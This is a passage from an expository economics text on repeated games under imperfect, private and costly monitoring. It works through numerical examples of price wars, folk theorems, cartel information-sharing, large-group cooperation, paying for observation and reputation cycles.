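Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, used this idea to explain price wars in cartels. In their model, as Levin (2006) describes it in *Repeated Games II*, firms choose their output privately and all see the market price, which also depends on random demand. A low price could therefore mean that a firm has secretly expanded its output or that demand is weak. When the price falls low enough, the firms compete for a while, then return to colluding. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms all know this, but they still have to fight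 the wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable. With the two-period punishment in the table, the players spend a sixth of their time punishing each other even though no one has defected.

### Finding the best punishment

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a general method for finding equilibrium payoffs. The method treats the players' expected future payoffs as promises, which avoids having to describe a strategy for every history. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can deliver each payoff in it by choosing actions today and promising, after each signal, a payoff from the same set, with no player gaining by deviating today. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, because the players can deliver each promised payoff in the same way in the next period.

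In the example, the set containing (0, 0) and (1.75, 1.75) is self-generating if the players can use a public random draw to choose between the two. They deliver 0 each by defecting and promising 0 again. They deliver 1.75 each by cooperating, then promising 1.75 after a good signal and an average of 1.47 after a bad one. With δ = 0.9, this gives each player 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1.47) = 1.75.

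The method also shows why the players cannot do better while treating each other alike. If v is the highest payoff they can both get, they cannot promise more than v after a good signal. They can deter defection only by promising less than v after a bad signal, which lowers their payoff by at least 0.25 per period.

When there are many possible signals, players also have to decide which ones to punish. Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing more signals less severely is usually inefficient, because it distinguishes good behavior from bad less well. In the best symmetric equilibrium of a cartel, firms therefore either restart that equilibrium or begin the worst one after each period, so they only ever produce two quantities.

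Suppose some of the bad signals in the example are "very bad". These appear with probability 0.01 if both players cooperate and 0.2 if one defects. The remaining bad signals appear with probability 0.09 and 0.3 in the same two cases. Players who punish only very bad signals lose 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.05 per period instead of 0.25. Each punishment has to be about twice as severe, but false alarms are a tenth as common.

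### Telling who cheated

With the original good and bad signals, even extremely patient players can't average more than 1.75 each if their strategies depend only on those signals. The signals don't show who defected, so any punishment has to fall on both players.

Suppose instead that the signal sometimes points to one player as a suspect. If both players cooperate, it points to each of them with probability 0.05. If one defects, it points to the defector with probability 0.45 and to the other player with probability 0.05. The players can respond by moving future payoffs from the suspect to the other player, for example by letting the other player defect more often for a while. Defecting raises a player's chance of being the suspect by 0.4, so a transfer worth 2.5 in current payoffs is enough to deter it, since the expected loss of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 offsets the gain from defecting. False alarms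 cancel out on average, because each player is as likely to receive a transfer as to give one.

But the players have to aim for slightly less than 2 each, because at exactly 2, one player can't gain without the other losing more. If they aim for 1.9 and δ is 0.99, a false alarm lowers the suspect's average future payoff to about 1.875 and raises the other player's to about 1.925, which is feasible. The more patient the players are, the smaller these adjustments are relative to their future payoffs, and the closer they can get to 2.

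Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this approach in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for public signals. Their theorem requires that different deviations by one player affect the signal probabilities in distinguishable ways (individual full rank), and that deviations by different players do too (pairwise full rank). Signals that meet these conditions can be very noisy if the players are patient enough.

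### Testing for cheating

The folk theorem describes which payoffs are possible, but it does not give players a simple rule to follow. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) propose a rule based on statistical tests, for players who agree to randomize and who see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. For example, two firms might agree to run promotions in a random 20% of weeks. If one firm runs promotions in 15 of 50 weeks instead of the expected 10, it may be cheating, or the extra promotions may be due to chance.

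The players keep to the agreement until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying, then switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-period game. A sensitive test starts too many punishments by mistake, and a cautious one lets cheating continue for longer. Let v be a player's payoff from the agreement, m the payoff during punishment and M the highest possible payoff. If the probability of ever punishing by mistake is at most γ and the test takes at most τ periods on average to detect a significant deviation, the agreement holds approximately if

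δ^τ ≥ (M − (1 − γ)v)/(M − m).

With M = 1, v = 0.6, m = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.54. Then δ must be at least 0.97 if detection takes 20 periods and at least 0.997 if it takes 200. If players could see the probabilities directly, a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

Capitaine and colleagues offer two kinds of test. The first monitors the whole history and keeps the probability of ever making a false accusation below γ, even in an endless game, but its guarantee covers only players who deviate in the same way in every period. The second examines play in separate blocks and covers any deviation, but it does not limit the chance of a false accusation over the whole game. With a 1% chance in each block, the chance of at least one false accusation in 100 blocks is about 63%. They compare such strategies to financial audits and the biological records that anti-doping agencies keep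 for athletes, where investigators act when results become too unlikely to have occurred without cheating.

### When each player sees something different

With a public signal, everyone knows when a punishment begins. Suppose instead that each player privately sees a signal of the other's action. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if the other cooperated and 0.5 if the other defected, and the two signals are independent given the actions. Each player plans to cooperate until seeing a bad signal and then defect forever.

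If player 1 sees a bad signal after the first period, player 1 knows it is a false alarm, because player 2 planned to cooperate. Player 1's best action now depends only on whether player 2 also saw a bad signal. The probability of that is 0.1 whatever player 1 saw, so player 1 expects player 2 to behave the same way after either signal. If cooperating is strictly better after a good signal, it is also strictly better after a bad one, and player 1 will not start the punishment. But if neither player reacts to the first signal, both can defect in the first period without being punished.

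The players also lose track of whether a punishment has begun. Suppose player 1 sees a good signal in the first period and a bad one in the second. The bad signal may be a false alarm, or player 2 may have seen a bad signal in the first period and started to punish. By Bayes' rule, the probability that player 2 has started punishing is 0.1 × 0.5/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.36. After a few more periods, each player's best action depends on beliefs about what the other has seen, which depend on the other's beliefs.

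A belief-free equilibrium avoids this problem by making each player's strategy optimal whatever the other has seen. In the example, each player can cooperate after a good signal, and cooperate with probability 1 − 1/(1.2δ) after a bad one, which is about 0.07 when δ = 0.9. A defection lowers the other player's probability of cooperating next period by 0.4/(1.2δ) = 1/(3δ), just enough to cancel the immediate gain, as in the earlier example of strangers with records. Each player is therefore always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and doesn't need to work out what the other has seen. If both start by cooperating, their average payoff is 1.75, the same as with the best symmetric response to the public signal.

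Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used equilibria of this kind in 2002 to show that patient players can cooperate when their private signals are almost perfect. These equilibria share a weakness with Takahashi's, which is that nobody has a positive reason to follow them.

Sugaya (2012) proved a folk theorem that does not require accurate signals. For almost every private monitoring structure in which each player has enough possible signals, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax levels. They review one another's behavior over long periods and use their actions to communicate. Over 100 periods in the example, a cooperator generates about 10 bad signals and a defector about 50, so the players can tell them apart almost perfectly. The difficulty is keeping players cooperating throughout a review, because a player who could tell that it was already going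 well or badly might stop cooperating.

### Comparing notes

Coordination is easier if the players can talk. If they all announce their private signals after each period, the announcements become a public history on which they can base punishments. But players might lie to avoid a punishment or to start one. In 1998, Kandori and Matsushima solved this by making each player's future payoff independent of their own announcement. A player then gains nothing by lying, and the others' announcements determine whether that player has cheated. This doesn't work in a two-player game, because the remaining players must be able to tell which of two suspects deviated.

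Here too, players are willing to tell the truth but don't strictly prefer to. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024) require any deviation that matters, whether in an action or a message, to lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They give conditions for a folk theorem under this stronger requirement. Players then cannot randomize, which can make the worst available punishment less severe. A player being punished must also strictly prefer their prescribed action, so the others may be unable to hold that player to the minmax payoff.

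A trusted third party can also help. In Aoyagi (1999), *Collusion through Mediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, a mediator collects the players' information and recommends actions to them. The players are free to disobey, but the threat of returning to an equilibrium of the one-period game deters them.

### Seeing only the neighbors

*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players on a network who observe their neighbors perfectly and no one else. They can send messages only to their neighbors, but their payoffs can depend on everyone's actions. A folk theorem holds if the set of feasible payoffs has enough dimensions and the network is 2-connected, meaning that the remaining players stay connected when any one is removed. Renault and Tomala had shown that the folk theorem can fail for some payoffs on any network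 that is not 2-connected.

For example, if four firms are in a line, A–B–C–D, and each sees only its neighbors' actions, then only B sees what A does. B could hide a deviation by A or invent one, and C and D could not check. If A and D are also neighbors, the line becomes a ring, and news about A can reach C through either B or D.

In Benso's equilibrium, players who see a deviation tell their neighbors, who pass the news on. Players attach a random number to each message to help expose lies. Once everyone knows who deviated, they punish that player and then reward those who took part in the punishment. The deviation goes unpunished during the communication phase, which lasts (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3) periods, where n′ is the length of the longest cycle in the network. That is 5 periods for a ring of four players and 119 for a ring of ten.

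Laclau considers players in a network whose payoffs depend only on their own and their neighbors' actions, and who see only their own payoffs. A folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbors. If two players had the same neighbors, nobody could tell which of them had deviated.

### When better monitoring helps cheaters

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that players can cooperate at least as well when public signals about their actions are more informative. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. The set of equilibrium payoffs with the first is then at least as large, because players can always agree to ignore the extra detail. In the example, they could treat bad and very bad signals alike and still get 1.75, but distinguishing them gives about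 1.95.

This argument does not work for private signals, because nobody can make a player ignore what only that player knows. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue that giving a cartel's members more information helps them detect cheating and adjust their prices to market conditions, but also helps a cheater choose when and how to cheat.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the third effect can be the only one that matters when a cartel divides up markets among its members. Each firm has lower costs in its home market, and the firms agree to stay out of one another's. A firm notices immediately if another enters its market, and it needs no information about other markets to set its own price. Details of its rivals' sales would only help it plan to enter their markets. They prove that, under these conditions, the firms need to be at least as patient to sustain the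 agreement with better information as with worse.

In one of their examples, each of ten firms has a home market where demand is either 3 or 4, minus the price. Producing costs nothing at home and 1 per unit abroad. If demand stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, a home firm charges 1.55 after low demand and 1.95 after high demand. A firm that invades without knowing which price it faces does best to charge just under 1.55, and earns about 1.07 per market on average. If it knows the prices to expect, it can undercut each one and earn about 1.35. The agreement therefore requires a δ of about 0.79 if firms see only total industry sales, and 0.82 if they also see each other's prices and sales.

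Several real cartels took care to hide such details. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator on which each secretly added its own sales, so that they saw only the total. The plasterboard, copper plumbing tube and low-density polyethylene cartels gave their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregate statistics. These cartels were plainly illegal anyway, so they were probably not hiding the details to comply with antitrust law. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only a weak statistical association between dividing markets and sharing coarse data, and most of their evidence comes from descriptions of individual cases. They also show that when firms cannot always detect entry, some transparency is best. The best amount is then lower when demand is more persistent, because past sales are a better guide for a cheater.

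A bidding ring can benefit from secrecy for a similar reason. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, study a ring that kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the other members when it was worried about defection. Suppose a job costs any member 80 and the lowest bid wins. If everyone knows the winner will bid 90, the ring earns 10, and a defector can earn almost 10 by bidding slightly less. If the winner bids a secret random amount between 90 and 100, the ring earns 15 on average, but a defector can still expect to earn at most 10. For the real ring, Kawai and colleagues estimate that randomizing bids could have increased profits by about 56%.

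### Large groups

David Hume thought that two neighbors could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the rest. Adding noise to what players observe makes this argument precise. A thousand players who see exactly how many of them cooperated can detect a single defection, but if they see only a noisy count, one defection hardly changes what they see.

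Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this influence with a concept from computer science called differential privacy. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, whenever one player changes action, the probability P(E) of any event E satisfies

P(E) ≤ e^ε P′(E) + γ,

where P′(E) is its probability after the change. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in any equilibrium based on public signals, no player can gain more than

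δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

in a single period by deviating. The reason is that a deviation can lower the player's expected future payoff only by changing the probabilities of the signals. If these hardly change, the threat of punishment can outweigh only a small immediate gain. Players must therefore be close to an equilibrium of the one-period game in every period.

Suppose players see the share who cooperated plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 players, one defection moves the share by 0.001 and changes the probability of any event by at most 0.008. If δ is 0.9, players can resist a temptation of at most 0.07 of the payoff range, but defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains 0.25. If δ is 0.99, the limit is 0.79, which does not rule out cooperation. With the same δ and 100,000 players, the limit falls to 0.008. Pai and colleagues prove a similar result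 for private signals, where play approximates a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game.

Players can try to overcome noise by collecting evidence for longer. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, derive a limit on how much this helps. If players review T periods at a time, the number of bad signals typically varies by about √T, so the chance that one period's signal decides the result of the review is about 1/√T. That result can affect about T periods of payoffs, so the incentive to cooperate grows only in proportion to √T, and players have to be about four times as patient to double the incentive.

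In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) combine this limit with group size. They assume that each player's action has a partly random individual result, and that the signal depends only on these results. Let C be the channel capacity, the most information that one period's signal can carry about these results. With N players, cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large. For example, a market price with ten possible values carries at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 units of information, however many firms there are. For cooperation to remain possible, 1/(1 − δ) must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of firms.

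If the players monitor each member separately, the capacity C grows with the group size N, and large groups are at much less of a disadvantage. Random audits that publicly reveal some members' results are nearly as good as any other signal with the same capacity. With them, a folk theorem holds as (1 − δ)N log(N)/C approaches zero.

Collective punishments such as price wars work far less well in large groups. Suppose, as before, that full cooperation gives everyone 2 and a defection gains 1. Each player's result is bad with probability 0.1 if they cooperate and 0.5 if they defect. The players see only the number of bad results, and they all defect forever if it reaches a cutoff. With 100 players and a cutoff of 11, there is a false alarm in 42% of periods, and a single defection raises this by only 5 percentage points. Even if the players start the punishment only some of the time, deterring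 defection would cost each of them about 7.9 per period, far more than the 2 they get from cooperating. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms for the same deterrent effect, but it also makes a single defection much less likely to matter, so players need to be more patient. To average at least 1, they need:

| Group size | Lowest workable cutoff | Largest possible 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.02 |
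| 30 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 33 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment can support any cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with the size of the group. They point out that large groups that cooperate usually punish individuals instead. For example, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, monitors each producer's sales. It can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, fine them and eventually seize their farms.

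## Paying to observe others

The signals discussed so far were free to the players, however noisy. But firms often have to pay for better information, for instance by sending staff to record a rival's prices. Whether the information is worth the cost depends on what the firms expect to find.

### Why nobody checks

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma can see each other's action only by paying for a check after the round. With δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18 to each player, while defecting gains 1. If detection ended cooperation forever, checking each round with probability 1/18 would be enough to deter a single defection. The players would have to check slightly more often once we subtract the cost of future checks from the 18. If a check costs 1, checking at about this rate lowers a player's average payoff by only about 0.06 per round.

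But neither player has a reason to monitor, even though it looks cheap. If player 2 is certain to cooperate, player 1 already knows what a check would show and can save the cost of checking. Player 2 can work this out and so defects, because a credible threat to punish detected defections doesn't deter player 2 without a credible threat to check.

Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, trace the problem to the secrecy of checking. If players could see who had checked, they could punish anyone who had not. In their model, players cannot detect each other's checks, so the only benefit of checking is the information it provides. Players also receive free noisy signals, but these are private, and it is hard to coordinate a punishment on evidence that only one player has.

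### Making a check worth its cost

Observing another player is worth paying for only if the result is uncertain and could change what the observer does next. Players can create this uncertainty by randomizing. For example, if each player deliberately defects in 5% of rounds, an observer can't be sure in advance whether the other player cooperated.

Randomizing alone is not enough, however. In the belief-free equilibria described earlier, defecting is always one of a player's best actions. A player who defects in every round and never checks therefore does as well as one who follows the equilibrium strategy, so no check is worth even a small cost. Awaya's objection to Takahashi's equilibrium has the same basis. Miyagawa and colleagues conclude that there must be times when a player strictly prefers to cooperate. But if the others know that a player is about to cooperate, they will not check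 that player, and the original problem returns.

One solution is to test whether players have checked. Suppose a player has to show what the partner did in the last round, and would guess wrong 5% of the time without checking. If a check costs 1, the penalty for a wrong answer must be at least 1/0.05 = 20. With δ = 0.9, losing all future cooperation would be a penalty of only 18, so no test could make the check worthwhile. With δ = 0.99, future cooperation is worth 198, so a penalty much milder than losing all of it would be enough.

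### Comparing announcements

Tests are simplest when players can talk. In *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, Ben-Porath and Kahneman studied games in which only some players can observe each player, but everyone can make public announcements. They showed that if at least two others observe each player, patient players can sustain any payoffs above what each can secure alone, because the observers' announcements can be compared.

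The same idea can give observers a reason to pay. Suppose a firm runs a promotion in a random half of all weeks, and two rivals must each announce whether it did. A rival who guesses without looking will contradict the other half the time. If looking costs 1, a contradiction must cost each of them at least 2. Nobody can tell which rival failed to look, so both have to suffer, but they never contradict each other as long as both look. (They would also agree if both always announced "no promotion" without looking, so comparing announcements does not rule out bad equilibria.)

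Kandori and Matsushima's method of keeping players honest would not work when players must pay to observe each other. It makes each player's future payoff independent of their own announcement, which removes the reason to lie but also the reason to pay for the information needed to announce truthfully.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved a folk theorem for costly observation in *Communication in repeated games with costly monitoring* (2003). If players can make public announcements and are sufficiently patient, they can sustain any payoffs in the interior of the feasible set above their minmax levels, even if observation is expensive.

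### An examination without words

Firms that announce their rivals' prices to one another may be breaking antitrust law. Miyagawa and colleagues show that players can test each other through their actions instead. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, their method works roughly as follows.

In most rounds, both players cooperate, but each deliberately defects with a small probability. After they act, a public random draw signals whether both should check or neither should. In the rare rounds when they check, another draw selects one of them, and if that player defected, permanent punishment begins with some probability. This probability is just high enough to make the players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to randomize. If checks take place in 5% of rounds, δ is 0.99 and the players' average payoff is 1.9, the punishment probability is about 0.21.

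If no punishment begins, the next round is an examination. One randomly chosen player must copy the action their partner took when last checked, so a player who did not check has to guess.

The partner won't pay to see the answer, because a partner who checked their own part of the record already knows what the answer should be. The partner relies on the free signal instead. That signal is private, so the partner has to report it in a later round by choosing one action for approval and another for disapproval. By design, the report matches the signal only 90% of the time, which gives the examined player a reason to pay to see the report.

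Finally, the players return to cooperation on terms that are slightly better for the examined player after an approval and slightly worse after a disapproval. Because checks are rare, these terms last for a long time, so even a small change in them matters a great deal. The method therefore works for any cost of checking. Rare checks also cost little per round, so the players can still get close to the payoffs they would have if checking were free.

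The free signals can carry very little information. The theorem requires only that each signal be possible after any actions, and that each player's action affect at least one other player's signal in some situation. With more than two players, the referee is a player whose signal depends on the examined player's action.

The "any cost" result assumes very patient players. Take the earlier signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 after cooperation and 0.5 after defection. Suppose players deliberately defect 5% of the time, a check costs 1, and approval rather than disapproval is worth 0.1 per round. The sufficient condition in Miyagawa and colleagues' proof outline requires δ above 0.9999 and checks in fewer than one round in 10,000. A method designed for this game could probably do better, but few real relationships last long enough for such rare checks to matter.

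In Flesch and Perea (2009), *Repeated games with voluntary information purchase*, players can buy information about any earlier round, not just the latest one. A player can therefore wait before deciding whether an old round is worth investigating. Their purchases are secret too. The three main theorems all require patient players and a set of feasible payoffs with as many dimensions as there are players, but they differ in other ways:

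| | Cost of observing | Players | Public announcements | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | Any | No special condition | Required | Sequential |
| Miyagawa and colleagues | Any | Two or more | Not required | Sequential |
| Flesch and Perea | Any fixed cost | At least three with four actions each, or four with three actions each | Not required | Nash, with an extension to sequential |

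(A sequential equilibrium also requires players to act sensibly, given reasonable beliefs, after events that should not have happened.)

Two other results apply when observation costs are small. *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003), an earlier paper by Miyagawa and colleagues, gives an approximate folk theorem for a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, for partnership games, and for games in which players can destroy a little of their own payoff. *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* shows that two players can cooperate efficiently without any free signals.

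Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008) stress the implication for antitrust law in the published version of their theorem, *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*. Antitrust law relies on evidence of explicit communication, and firms that can observe one another accurately, even at high cost, could in principle collude without leaving such evidence. It is less clear whether firms would ever settle on anything as elaborate as these examinations.

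### Buying a firm's record

Customers who deal with a firm only once have a simpler reason to pay for information: they don't know what kind of firm it is. In Liu (2011), *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, a long-lived firm is either good or opportunistic, and only the firm knows which. Each customer in turn decides how much of the firm's past behavior to pay to see.

If nobody bought records, an opportunistic firm would cheat every time, and a record of even one transaction would be very useful. If everyone bought long records, cheating would be costly for the firm, and customers might learn little from the records. The working-paper version, *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2006), shows that customers therefore randomize how much of the record they buy, but do not randomize their actions once they have seen it.

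The opportunistic firm behaves well until its last fraud is too old to appear in the longest record any customer buys. It then cheats the customers who trust it most and starts to rebuild its reputation.

Suppose half of all firms are good, customers buy records of at most three transactions, and an opportunistic firm repeatedly behaves well three times and then cheats once. A customer who sees three clean transactions should believe that the firm is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8, up from 0.5. But any opportunistic firm with such a record is about to cheat, so the customer has a 20% chance of being cheated, compared with 12.5% for a customer who bought no record.

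This strict cycle is not an equilibrium. Customers who saw a recent fraud would know that the firm was rebuilding its reputation and was safe for now, so they would trust it more than a firm with a clean record. The firm would then have no reason to keep its record clean. Customers will pay for records and avoid firms with bad ones only if an opportunistic firm sometimes cheats while it is rebuilding too.

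Liu proves that every equilibrium has these cycles of building and spending a reputation, for a wide class of games and several ways of pricing information. If the cost is proportional to the length of the record, the equilibrium is essentially unique. Costly records therefore discipline an opportunistic firm some of the time but never permanently reveal its type, because later customers do not see old frauds unless they pay to look that far back.

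### Choosing a signal each period

Information about a state can be useful immediately, without any threat of punishment. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Stochastic Game with Interactive Information Acquisition*, study players who choose an information source in every period. In their road network example, a delivery company may subscribe to an accurate but expensive traffic service, while commuters use a cheaper, less accurate one. The routes they choose then affect traffic for everyone.

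Each period begins with a new state that nobody can see. The players simultaneously choose their sources, each receives a private signal, and they then choose their actions. At the end of the period, the state and all the actions become public. This disclosure keeps the problem manageable because it removes any differences in what players know about the past. Everyone can calculate the next state's probabilities from the last state and actions, so players need beliefs only about the current state and the others' current signals.

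In equilibrium, players must act optimally given their signals and choose their sources optimally given how everyone will act. For example, each of the two transmitters from earlier sees its own channel for free. Suppose that seeing the other's channel costs 0.2 per period.

In one equilibrium, only player 1 pays for information, and gives way when both channels are good. Player 1 averages 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28, compared with 0.12 without the information. Player 2 averages 1.20 and would learn nothing useful from paying, but gains much more from player 1's information than player 1 does.

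Zhang and Zhu prove that for any number of sources and possible signals, a stationary equilibrium exists for at least one set of sources. This does not guarantee an equilibrium for every set that providers might offer. Some sets might have no equilibrium, partly because players in this model can randomize their actions but not their choice of source.

### When to buy

In a large market, a firm usually gains little by watching its competitors, as the earlier bounds show, but it may gain a lot by learning about a state that affects everyone. If the state never changes, the firm needs to buy the information only once and has to decide when.

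Bernardo D'Auria and Markus Fischer analyze the choice of whether to pay for information in *Mean field games with option to buy information*. Each player controls how their position moves, subject to random noise. A player's costs depend on their position and actions, the population distribution and a hidden state s, which has known probabilities μ(s). At any time before the end of the game, a player can pay h to learn s.

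Let Vₛ(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onward for a player at position x who knows that the state is s. A player who buys the information at time t pays the price and then faces one of these costs, so the expected total is

G(t, x) = h(t, x) + Σ μ(s) Vₛ(t, x).

The player can still use the original probabilities μ(s) because the noise is unrelated to the state, players do not see the population, and an uninformed player's actions cannot depend on the state. The player therefore chooses when to become informed, and how to move until then, to minimize the expected running costs up to that time plus G. D'Auria and Fischer prove that this stopping problem has the same value as the original one. Stopping resembles selling an asset, since the player gives up the chance to wait in return for a known expected value.

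In one of their examples, the hidden state is a target at −1 or +1, with equal probability. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and has one unit of time. Moving at speed a carries a penalty of a²/2 per unit of time, and each player's final penalty is the square of their distance from the target. An uninformed player tries to stay at 0, since moving in either direction is as likely to hurt as to help, while an informed player moves steadily toward the target.

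If we ignore the other players for now, knowing the target with time r left is worth 2r/(1 + 2r). This is 0.67 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 0.17 with a tenth of the time left. If the price stays the same, players should buy immediately or never, because they learn nothing by waiting and have less time to use the information.

Players are also penalized for ending up on the same side as the crowd. This makes no difference if everyone is uninformed, because the crowd is then centered on 0. If everyone buys the information, they all move toward the target, which makes being near it less attractive. With a noise level of σ = 0.5 and D'Auria and Fischer's formula for crowding, the information is then worth only about 0.46.

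Everyone buying at the start is therefore an equilibrium if the price is below 0.46, and nobody buying is an equilibrium if it is above 0.67. At a price of 0.55, neither is an equilibrium, because a player would want to buy if nobody else did, but not if everyone did. Only some of the players can buy in equilibrium at that price.

Players may want to wait if the price depends on time and position. In another example, they buy once their position is within cσ√(T − t) of the center, where T is the end of the game and c is a constant. With c = σ = T = 1, they buy within 1 of the center near the start, but only within 0.5 after three-quarters of the time has passed. Players who start outside this region wait, and those who never enter it never buy. D'Auria and Fischer chose the price to produce this boundary, so the example shows only that waiting can be optimal.

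They also prove that an equilibrium of the continuum game gives an ε-equilibrium with many players, where ε approaches zero as the number of players grows. The deviating player may know everyone's starting position and random noise, but does not see how the others move. This restriction is important because a player who could watch the crowd move toward +1 would learn the target that way and have much less reason to pay for it.

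### Paying to keep learning

Information often arrives gradually, so players have to decide how long to keep paying. *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction* (Souganidis, Xu and Zariphopoulou, 2026) studies a large population of players trying to learn which of two possibilities is true. Players start with different beliefs and pay to watch a noisy signal. When they stop, they choose one possibility and are penalized if they are wrong.

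A player's best strategy has two thresholds, which can change over time. The player keeps learning while their belief is between the thresholds, then stops. Other players' actions matter because the signal can get worse as people stop watching it. For example, when traders sell their holdings and leave a market, prices become noisier and the remaining traders learn less from them.

In one version of this example, the signal's strength is β₀ − β₁F, where F is approximately the share of traders who have left. Information arrives at a rate proportional to the square of this strength. If β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the strength falls from 1 to 0.75 when half the traders have left, so the rest receive information at 56% of the original rate.

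To see how this affects the thresholds, suppose that a wrong choice costs 1, watching costs 0.05 per unit of time, there is no deadline and traders expect the current signal strength to last. The classical solution for a single player then gives:

| Share who have left | Signal strength | Rate of information | Stop when this confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 87% |
| Half | 0.75 | 56% | 78% |
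| Nearly all | 0.5 | 25% | 65% |

The traders who remain settle for weaker evidence because better evidence has become too expensive. Traders who expect the signal to get worse have another reason to stop early.

Other players can also change the cost of learning without changing the strength of the signal. In an example about product reviews, attention declines as more customers decide, which raises the cost of learning for the rest. In another example, product teams learn less from their experiments as other teams finish theirs. Souganidis and colleagues suggest this could lead to both early-stopping and late-experimentation equilibria, since a team that expects the others to finish soon has less to gain by continuing.

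They prove that an equilibrium exists if the signal always has some minimum informativeness, watching it always has a positive cost, and the influence of those who have stopped builds up gradually. If N players follow the continuum equilibrium, each can gain at most order 1/√(N − 1) by deviating, so halving this bound takes about four times as many players.

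## When hiding the shared state helps cooperation

Free information can't hurt someone making a decision alone, because they can ignore it, but it can hurt a group of players, because each player can't make the others ignore it. In the earlier example, one of the transmitters lost 0.72 per period when it could see the other's channel and the other knew this.

Revealing information early can also prevent people from sharing risk. Suppose two farmers each have a field. One field will flood, with equal probability for each, and the other will yield 100 sacks of grain. If the farmers agree in advance to share the harvest equally, each is sure of 50 sacks. If a forecast first reveals which field will flood, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer (1971), *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Vives, in *Endogenous Public Information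 and Welfare in Market Games*, describes it as the destruction of insurance opportunities.

People who want to coordinate may also rely too heavily on a public signal. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that noisy public information can lower welfare in a network with a small, dense core. Core members follow the signal to coordinate with one another, even though it may be wrong. The people around them must then choose between matching the core and matching the true state.

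The value of information is the change in a stated outcome, such as the average payoff or the cooperation rate, when players gain an observation. In repeated games, this value can be negative because the observation lets players see when defecting is most profitable.

### When the temptation to defect varies

Suppose that in each round, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. The gain from defecting is either 1 or 3, with equal probability, independently of earlier rounds. The players plan either to both cooperate or to both defect in each round, and any departure from the plan leads to permanent defection.

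If the players learn the size of the gain from defecting only after they play, a player who defects expects to gain (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and loses future cooperation worth 2δ/(1 − δ). The players can therefore always cooperate if δ is at least 0.5. If they see the gain before playing, future cooperation must be worth at least 3 to stop them from defecting when the gain is 3, which requires a δ of at least 0.6.

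At δ = 0.55, future cooperation is worth at most 2.44. Players who can see the temptation therefore cooperate only when it is low, which cuts their average payoff from 2 to 1. They can still sustain cooperation in the low-temptation rounds because future cooperation is then worth 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, more than the gain of 1 from defecting.

Information doesn't always hurt in such games. If the larger gain is 5 instead of 3, players who cannot see it face an average temptation of 3 and may be unable to cooperate at all. Seeing it lets them cooperate at least when the temptation is low:

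| Discount factor | Gain of 1 or 3, unseen | Gain of 1 or 3, seen | Gain of 1 or 5, unseen | Gain of 1 or 5, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.71 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 0.71 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even when both players are better off if neither sees the temptation, each would gain by secretly seeing it. In the first game with δ = 0.55, a player who did could cooperate until the temptation was high and then defect, raising their discounted average payoff from 2 to about 2.17. The players would therefore need a way to ensure that neither looked.

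### Price cuts in booms

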